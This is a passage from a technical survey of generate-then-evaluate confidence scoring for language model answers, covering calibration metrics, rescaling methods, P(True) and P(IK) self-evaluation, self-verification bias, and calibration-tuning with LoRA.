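# Scoring a language model's answers after generation: generate-then-evaluate confidence methods

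## What a confidence score is and how two-stage scoring works

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Generate-then-evaluate methods produce this score in two stages. First, the target model writes a complete answer, and then an evaluator scores it. The evaluator may be a second language model, a small classifier, or the target model under a new prompt. A person can treat a low score as a reason to check the answer, and software can use it to withhold the answer or pass the question to someone qualified.

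### Confidence, uncertainty and capability

Confidence here is the conditional probability P(correct | x, ŷ), where x is the question and ŷ is the target model's answer. Papers often conflate it with uncertainty, which describes how widely the model's possible answers to x are spread and does not depend on which answer it gave. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) writes uncertainty as U(x) and confidence as C(x, y), and gives the example of a model whose predictions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures uncertainty and is the same for every value drawn. Confidence in a drawn value y could be −|y − μ|/σ, which falls as y moves away from μ.

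For text, *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the question of France's capital. Uncertainty needs the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, while confidence concerns one of them. Suppose a model answers "Paris" nine times in ten and "Lyon" once. Its uncertainty is low and is the same number on all ten occasions, so an evaluator that reported it would make the Lyon answer look as safe as the others. *Generating with Confidence* found in its experiments that confidence was the more reliable indicator of whether a given response was right. (Low spread is no guarantee of truth either. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has no spread at all.)

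The chance that the model would solve the question on a new attempt is a separate quantity. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define the expected accuracy μ(x) as the share of correct answers over infinitely many samples. They use "capability calibration" for agreement between confidence scores and μ(x), and "response calibration" for agreement between confidence scores and the correctness of a single sampled answer. If a model gets a question right in seven samples out of ten, the ideal capability score is 0.7. The ideal response score for any one of those ten answers is 1 or 0, because the answer is already fixed. An evaluator gives a score in between when it lacks the information to tell whether that answer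 is correct.

Yang and colleagues make the relation exact with squared errors. Write C(x, ŷ) for the correctness label, 1 or 0, and s for the score:

$$L_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - C(x_i,\hat y_i))^2 \qquad L_{\text{capability}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \mu_i)^2$$

The capability loss equals the expected response loss minus the average variance of correctness. For a single question, this variance is μ(1 − μ). With μ = 0.7 and s = 0.7, the capability loss is zero and the expected response loss is 0.21, the lowest possible for a method that gives every answer to the question the same score. An evaluator that takes the answer into account can achieve a lower expected response loss by scoring correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

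The right target depends on how the score will be used. Yang and colleagues compared predictors of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, on the MATH-500 set of competition problems, estimating μ from 100 samples per question. With Qwen3-8B and k = 64, a perfect response-level score (the true label of one sample) had a mean squared error of 0.154, while a small classifier trained on expected accuracy had an error of 0.013. They recommend response calibration for judging a single answer that somebody is about to rely on, which is the natural target of two-stage scoring.

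### The shared template

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, describe a cycle in which one estimates confidence, determines correctness, narrows the gap between them and measures what gap remains. For an evaluator that has to learn its task, the work breaks down further:

1. The developer runs the target model on questions with known answers and stores what it writes. Where access allows, the developer also stores token probabilities or hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each token.
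2. A grader marks every answer right or wrong.
3. The developer decides what information the evaluator will receive.
4. The developer picks the training target, either the 1-or-0 label or an accuracy averaged over a group of answers.
5. Training adjusts the evaluator until its outputs lie close to those targets.
6. On graded answers held back from training, the developer fits a simple function that rescales the scores.
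7. The evaluator scores new answers, for which nobody has supplied the correct one.

Every later number depends on how the answers are graded. Most questions have more than one acceptable answer, so *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "correctness function" to decide whether a given text is good. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) counted a chatbot's answer as right if it contained any listed alias of the reference answer. Compared with human judgment, this rule had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.91. When one question asked for the tool used to sharpen a knife and the chatbot named a whetstone instead of the reference answer, "steel", two annotators marked it wrong and one marked it right. An evaluator trained on such labels learns to predict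 the grader's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

Methods that only prompt a model skip the training steps, though they still need graded answers for testing and usually for rescaling. What separates one method from another comes down to four choices:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The target model prompted again, a fine-tuned copy of it, another language model, a small classifier |
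| Access to the target model | Text only (black-box), token probabilities, hidden states and weights (white-box) |
| Evaluator's input | The question and answer, several sampled answers, internal signals |
| Training target | None, the correctness label, an accuracy averaged over a group of answers |

Hidden states require white-box access, so they can't be used to score a model available only through a text interface. Xie and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which a third-party model whose internals are accessible scores the closed model's text. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2024) call these third-party models surrogate models in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, and note that using them assumes the two models are similar.

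Researchers don't agree on which model must do the evaluating in a generate-then-evaluate method. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) defines the paradigm as obtaining an answer and then scoring it with an auxiliary model. But its next example is P(True), which prompts the target model to judge its own answer, and elsewhere it lists prompting the original model again alongside auxiliary models. Other researchers classify methods by the order of events. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts fifteen methods into "single-turn" and "double-turn", where double-turn means a secondary query after the answer exists, whichever model receives it. This wider reading matches how researchers group and compare the methods. Under it, only some generate-then-evaluate methods have the overhead of a second model. A small classifier on hidden states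 that the target model has already computed adds very little.

### Measuring a confidence score

A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency: of the answers scored 0.8, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. A finite test set cannot verify this at each value, so they sort the n answers into M bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. Expected calibration error is the weighted average gap:

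$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean of (s − z)², where s is the score and z is the correctness label. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher values are better for AUROC.

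An example with ten answers shows how ECE, the Brier score and AUROC differ. Five answers have a score of 0.9, and four of them are right. The other five have a score of 0.3, and two of them are right. In each bin, accuracy differs from the score by 0.1 (0.8 against 0.9, and 0.4 against 0.3), so the ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 in the high group and 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 in the low group. Their total is 2.10, and dividing by ten answers gives 0.21. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

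Now replace every score with 0.6, the overall accuracy:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (the first row, rescaled) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant has perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust, so ECE alone is not enough to rank methods. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Zhang, Liu and Patras used P(True) and APRICOT, a small text model trained to score answers, to score the model Llama2-7B's answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. P(True) had a slightly better ECE than APRICOT (0.075 against 0.084), but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, while APRICOT's was 0.82.

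Geng and colleagues point out that ECE also varies with the width of the bins. AUROC measures how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which ECE does not, but it doesn't measure calibration. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, however far the scores then are from the actual rate of correct answers.

The Brier score avoids the problem with constant scores because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported score equals the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, given the evaluator's information, and the evaluator reports s. The expected penalty is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when s = p. Log loss, which is −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 receives a penalty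 of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss.

Confidence scores are often used to make yes-or-no decisions. In selective prediction, a system gives an answer only when its score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that outputs "I do not know" below the threshold. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives where the threshold should be. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, an abstention gains 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t reflects how much the user minds errors. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is at least zero exactly when p ≥ t. So a user with t = 0.5, for whom an error loses as much as a right answer gains, should accept answers with at least an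 even chance of being right.

On the ten answers above, with t = 0.5, the 0.9-and-0.3 evaluator releases five answers and nets 4 − 1 = 3. The constant score releases all ten and nets 6 − 4 = 2, so the evaluator's ranking improves the result. At t = 0.85, where the penalty for an error is 5.67, the evaluator does worse than the constant. Its scores of 0.9 still pass, and the five released answers net −1.67, while the constant releases nothing and nets zero. The rescaled scores of 0.8 would also have released nothing. When the threshold is set from the error penalty, scores need the right values as well as the right order.

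Researchers often compare methods across all thresholds using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which summarizes how the error rate among released answers changes as the share released grows. AURC uses the scores only to rank answers. Wu and colleagues built the Behavioral Alignment Score by averaging the gain over all values of t from 0 to 1. The result is s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, so a few very confident errors can give an otherwise decent model a poor result.

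### Rescaling the scores

Raw scores often need correction. Wu and colleagues prompted twelve language models to state a confidence along with each answer and found expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.49 and 0.84 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Rescaling corrects the scores without changing the evaluator. It passes them through a function with few parameters, which the developer fits on held-out graded answers.

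Platt scaling converts a score s to its logit z = ln(s/(1 − s)), which can range from minus to plus infinity, and outputs σ(az + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a logit back into a probability. The parameters a and b are chosen to minimise log loss on the held-out answers. Temperature scaling outputs σ(z/T) with a single parameter T; as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it is Platt scaling with the shift b set to zero. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot help an evaluator whose scores cluster around 0.5 when only a fifth of the answers are right, whereas Platt scaling can lower those scores with a negative b.

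In the ten-answer example, Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.59 and b ≈ 0.09 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.4, which gives the last row of the table. The fit is perfect only because there are two parameters for two distinct scores, and the same answers are used for fitting and testing. AUROC does not change, because any positive a keeps the scores in the same order. Zhang, Liu and Patras applied Platt scaling to Llama2-7B, using the probability of the whole answer as the score. On SciQ, it cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.101 and left AUROC at 0.614. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.126 to 0.140, so fitting on held-out data does not guarantee a lower ECE.

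More flexible functions include histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function. The step function never decreases, so isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two scores. It can still correct a lot of overconfidence. When Yang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B's stated chance of solving SimpleQA questions, the capability version of the Brier score fell from 0.467 to 0.027. More flexible methods don't always work better, though. Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and document classifiers, and temperature scaling beat the others on most of the image tasks. On one image network, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

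All of this assumes that the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. A correction that works for trivia questions may be badly wrong for medical questions, where the accuracy of the answers and the behaviour of the raw scores can both differ.

### Scoring before, during and after the answer

In one-pass scoring, the target model produces the confidence in the same generation as the answer, so no second stage is needed. The prompt may ask for an answer followed by a percentage, for instance, or the model may express its confidence through a special token, as in GrACE. One-pass and two-stage scoring differ less than their names suggest, because each token depends on all earlier ones, so a percentage that follows the answer also depends on it. But a separate stage can use a different prompt or a different model, or be trained without affecting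 how the target model answers.

The other related method scores the question before the model answers it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) collects confidence both before and after the same answer. The model first estimates its confidence from the question alone. It then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that doesn't mention confidence. In a final prompt, it receives the question and its stored answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

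*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) measured how much a finished response improves a confidence score. It tested CoCal, a small network that computes confidence from the internal states of Qwen3-8B, before and after the model wrote its response. In one domain, waiting for the response raised AUROC from 0.785 to 0.884 and lowered ECE from 0.124 to 0.103. In the other, AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.725 and ECE fell from 0.268 to 0.104. The early score was ready in 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the late one took tens to hundreds of seconds. Nearly all of the longer time was spent writing the response, which a user who wants an answer has to wait for anyway. The early score is therefore most useful for deciding whether to run the model, or which model to run.

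### Early work in translation and dialogue

Two-stage scoring is older than current language models. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, report that it was already widespread in speech recognition but almost unknown elsewhere in language processing. They applied it to a tool that suggests the next few words to a human translator. A small neural network received the translation model's probability for a suggestion, along with other features such as sentence length and the number of unknown words, and output the probability that the suggestion was correct. A suggestion counted as correct if the same words appeared, properly aligned, in a reference translation.

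Gandrabur and Foster gave two practical reasons for using a separate model, and both still apply. It can use signals that predict errors but don't help choose the output, and it is small enough to retrain quickly for a new domain. In their results, the separate model helped less when the translation model's own probabilities were better. Their network raised the area under their version of the ROC curve from 0.802 to 0.868 for a translation model with poor probabilities, but only from 0.858 to 0.864 for one with better probabilities. For the second model, a simpler network without a hidden layer did worse than the translation model's own probability. *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004), by a larger team that included Gandrabur and Foster, extended the approach to whole sentences and single words of Chinese-to-English output. The team found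 that "correct" has no obvious meaning in translation and proposed several definitions.

Mielke and colleagues applied the idea to open-ended question answering with BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. They trained a calibrator on 50,000 automatically graded TriviaQA answers, using BlenderBot's hidden states for the question and the answer as input. When the calibrator's score fell below 0.375, a modified version of the chatbot rewrote the answer in hedged language ("I'm not sure, but..."). Among answers that human judges considered confident in tone, the share that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793.

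The calibrator's ECE was 0.018, but a constant score of 0.048 would have an ECE of about zero, because BlenderBot got only 4.8% of the questions right. Log loss is more informative. The constant would get about 0.19, a version of the calibrator with only the question's hidden states got 0.180, and the full calibrator got 0.165. The question-only version's improvement over the constant is therefore less than half the full calibrator's, although Mielke and colleagues describe it as almost as reliable. They also trained BERT, a separate text model, to do the same job from the words alone, and it got a log loss of 0.164.

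## Asking the same model whether its answer is true

The evaluator that takes the least work to set up is the target model itself, prompted a second time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave this idea its best-known form, P(True). The target model first answers the question in the ordinary way, for example with "George Washington was the first president." The developer then puts the question and this answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The model doesn't have to write an assessment. The developer reads the probabilities of the two options as the next token and takes the share that belongs to True:

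$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

### From two logits to a score

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a number whose exponential is proportional to the probability that the token comes next. Suppose "True" has a logit of 2.0 and "False" a logit of 0.5. Since e^2.0 ≈ 7.39 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, the score is 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so it also equals σ(2.0 − 0.5), where σ is the logistic function used in Platt scaling.

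Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same word, such as "True" with and without a leading space, or in capitals. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probability over all of them. If 𝒯 is the set of variants of "True" and ℱ the set of variants of "False", then

$$\ell_{\text{True}} = \ln\sum_{v\in\mathcal T} e^{\ell_v} \qquad \ell_{\text{False}} = \ln\sum_{v\in\mathcal F} e^{\ell_v} \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

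In the example, suppose "True" with a leading space has a logit of 1.0 and "False" with a leading space has a logit of 1.8. The total for True becomes 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and the total for False becomes 1.65 + 6.05 = 7.70. The score is now 0.57, only slightly above 0.5, whereas code that overlooked the variants would have reported 0.82.

Dividing by the total probability of the two options matters too, because the model may put much of its probability on tokens that mean neither true nor false. Suppose one answer gets 0.30 for Yes and 0.02 for No, and another gets 0.40 and 0.45. The second answer has the higher raw probability of Yes, but after division the scores are 0.94 and 0.47, so the first ranks higher. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the effect of division on five open-weight models. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.520 to 0.775 and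 made practically no difference to GLM-4 9B (0.749 and 0.748).

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models were pretrained to predict text and had no later training on human preferences. The five tasks were TriviaQA, simple arithmetic, Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems with written solutions) and HumanEval (writing Python functions).

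With a fixed prompt that contained six worked examples, the 52B model's scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated. A typical answer scored near 0.5, and almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. Adding twenty graded examples from the same task to the prompt improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. Platt scaling does roughly the same thing with held-out answers, and both methods require somebody to grade answers for the task. The 2022 paper's good calibration results therefore apply to a setting in which the developer already has some graded answers.

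The other improvement was to sample five of the model's answers to each question and list them before asking whether one of them was true. In the researchers' example, the question is who the third US president was, the list contains James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". This helped significantly on the short-answer tasks and less on code and GSM8K. Combining twenty examples with five sampled answers gave the best Brier score on every task.

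Later evidence on the extra samples is mixed. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried a similar prompt with Google's PaLM-2 Large in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. Listing the other candidates lowered AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but raised it from 0.523 to 0.552 on summaries of Reddit posts. Their list left out duplicates, though, so the model could not see how often it had given each answer.

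Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers scoring above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than answers overall, and that the gap grew with model size. They concluded that as models improve, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

The same paper introduced a companion score, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which is estimated without a proposed answer. The researchers added a value head, an extra output that produces a single number, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". If the head outputs p, the log loss for that question is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 2/3, so the head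 learns to predict the share of right answers.

P(IK) estimates the model's expected accuracy on a question, μ(x), while P(True) estimates whether one particular answer is correct. P(IK) therefore gives "Paris" and "Lyon" the same score when they answer the same question. It also measures the model's success more than its knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans, an AI researcher.

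The 52B model learned P(IK) well on trivia, but its scores transferred unevenly to other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on four tasks (trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and code):

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
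| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On Lambada, the trivia-trained head gave low scores to everything, so its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Some of the transfer was better. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%, although training had included no such articles.

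### Why checking could be easier than answering

Checking an answer to a factual question should be easier for a model than producing one, because it only has to choose between two tokens instead of generating the right sequence from its whole vocabulary. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that they could control exactly what each model had seen. They fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated the facts. The models consistently learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. For real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also gained recognition before recall as written coverage of the events grew.

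This supports the idea behind P(True), but the wrong answers in these tests came from the researchers. In two-stage scoring, the evaluator meets the target model's own mistakes, and those are answers that the same weights made probable a moment earlier. How plausible a wrong answer is makes a large difference. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) — 

an experiment with planted wrong answers — reports a mean stated confidence of 0.31 for wrong answers that were hard to rule out, 0.12 for easy ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones. A model's own errors tend to be of the hard kind.

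### Why the judge may repeat the mistake

A model that holds a false belief can state it when answering and then endorse it when evaluating that answer. Davidson and colleagues observed something close to this after training models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. When asked the question directly, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports rarely contain one.

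Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured the problem on questions about medical images. Six open-weight models answered the questions and then judged the answers in a fresh context. On average they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged the other models' errors without knowing where they came from. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the new solutions repeated the original error or one compatible with it. (Medical images are a hard case. The same paper found false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions.)

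Part of the bias comes from the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. A developer can remove this effect by presenting every answer as somebody else's. But the judges in Jin and colleagues' test favoured their own errors even when the answers had no labels, so relabelling can't remove all of the bias.

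Stronger models have the problem too. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 39.1% of a set of riddles in Indian languages. When asked whether each answer was correct, yes or no, it confirmed all of its right answers but rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed answers would raise accuracy to about 40.2%. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers very difficult mathematics, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that smaller models' answers were always easier to judge.

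### What the second step adds to answer likelihood

A second prompt is only worth its cost if it improves on numbers that the first step already provides. Phalod tested this on multiple-choice questions with five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, all far weaker than current commercial systems. There are two baselines. LL-AVG averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, LL-SUM adds them up, and each converts the results into probabilities over the options. The second step asks the model whether the option that LL-AVG chose is correct. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. The table gives AUROC for the default prompt:

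| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: P(True) | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

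On the science questions, the second step clearly helped the two Qwen models and Phi-2. With errors capped at 10% of the questions it answers, Qwen-7B can answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using LL-SUM and under 1% using LL-AVG. On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than LL-SUM for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it usually scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Rewording the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

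These results fit the idea that a model rechecking its answer can catch slips but not false beliefs, which TruthfulQA was designed to draw out. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two datasets differ in other ways. The comparison with LL-SUM is also imperfect, because LL-SUM scores the options selected by its own method, which sometimes differ from the answers P(True) scores. Better ranking did not bring better calibration. On ARC, Qwen-7B's P(True) had an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.166 for LL-AVG.

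LL-SUM compares much less well with the second step when the model writes its answer freely, because longer answers get lower totals whether or not they are right. On TruthfulQA with free answers, Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.398 for PaLM-2's summed likelihood, 0.501 for the average and 0.738 for the second step. With GPT-3, the second step reached only 0.485, which is below chance but above both likelihoods. On the Reddit summaries, the second step was slightly worse than the average likelihood (0.523 against 0.532). The second step is most likely to help when the answers are free text and the model is strong enough to detect its own errors, but a developer can only confirm that on graded answers from the same task.

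### What changed after 2022

After pretraining, most current models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good outputs. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such models and found them badly overconfident, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the overconfidence. For example, a logit of 5 becomes 2, which lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.88.

Xie, Liu and Yao found that newer models' scores ranked answers fairly well but were poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, with no graded examples in the prompt, the AUROC of the yes-or-no score ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across five models, while ECE reached 0.411. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. In one application, Qwen3-4B looked up documents whenever its score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, so only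 about 6% of the scores lay between those thresholds. Such scores give users almost no control if they want to set the threshold according to how serious an error would be.

The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, which keeps pushing probability towards whatever earns more reward. Its experiment is less conclusive than its theory because Qwen3-4B had already been trained this way. Another round of reinforcement learning left average AUROC almost unchanged and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.135. Fine-tuning on graded judgements, which the next section examines, lowered ECE to 0.034.

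P(True) isn't guaranteed to rank answers reasonably well either. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For Gemini, it was 0.507, compared with 0.812 for the confidence the model stated as a number.

### Asking for a written number after the answer

A written number also works when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* used this variant with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt after the answer told the models not to solve the problem again. The table compares these estimates with the ones the models gave before answering:

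| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

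Seeing the answer improved Claude's estimates most on mathematics, where its earlier estimates ranked no better than chance. It barely improved calibration on trivia, where there is little reasoning to inspect. On logic puzzles, Claude's estimates got worse after it read its own solution, perhaps because a long argument looks convincing even when it is wrong. The experiment capped outputs at 450 tokens, which is short for a mathematical solution, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length.

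The study then repeated the procedure in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the questions and prompts changed the ECE of the "after" estimates only slightly, by between −0.016 and +0.045. The models were much worse at judging their answers to a separate set of 201 questions about local events, which Marathi speakers wrote from regional news. After answering, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.287 and an AUROC of 0.579, while Claude had an ECE of 0.255 and an AUROC of 0.616. The models' knowledge seems to have mattered more than the language of the question, although the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways.

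Two annotators sorted 200 of the wrong answers by cause. The model's confidence was highest for those that contained invented facts, averaging 0.84 before it answered and still 0.76 afterwards.

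## Fine-tuning a model on graded answers

Prompting a model to judge its own answer relies only on what the model learned in earlier training. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that this is not enough for free-text answers. In their method, calibration-tuning, the developer collects the target model's answers, grades them, and fine-tunes a copy of the model to predict the grades.

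### The training procedure

The target model first answers each training question, taking the most probable token at every step. A grader then marks the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the grader only compares option letters. For free text, Kapoor and colleagues gave the question, the reference answer and the target model's answer to another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Simple text matching wrongly rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and wrongly accepts "a bank run" as the word for moving quickly on foot because the phrase contains "run".

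Kapoor and colleagues compared the graders with human grading on five subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The target model's accuracy according to text matching differed from its accuracy according to human graders by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The average difference was 8.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 for its speed and cost. Its labels may contain more errors than the 8.7-point difference suggests, because wrong answers marked correct and correct answers marked wrong cancel out in the overall accuracy.

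Next, the developer appends a question asking whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The score is the probability of "ii" divided by the combined probability of "i" and "ii". Training minimises the log loss (cross-entropy) between this score and the correctness label.

Kapoor and colleagues tuned six models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The roughly 20,000 training questions came from 16 public datasets covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. They used another 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling. A training run on four graphics processors took about one to three GPU-days (a GPU-day is one processor working for a day).

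### LoRA and the removable adapter

Retraining billions of weights on a few thousand labels would be expensive, so Kapoor and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A. For an input vector x, the layer computes

$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. Kapoor and colleagues set r = 8 and α = 32, so B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training changes only B and A.

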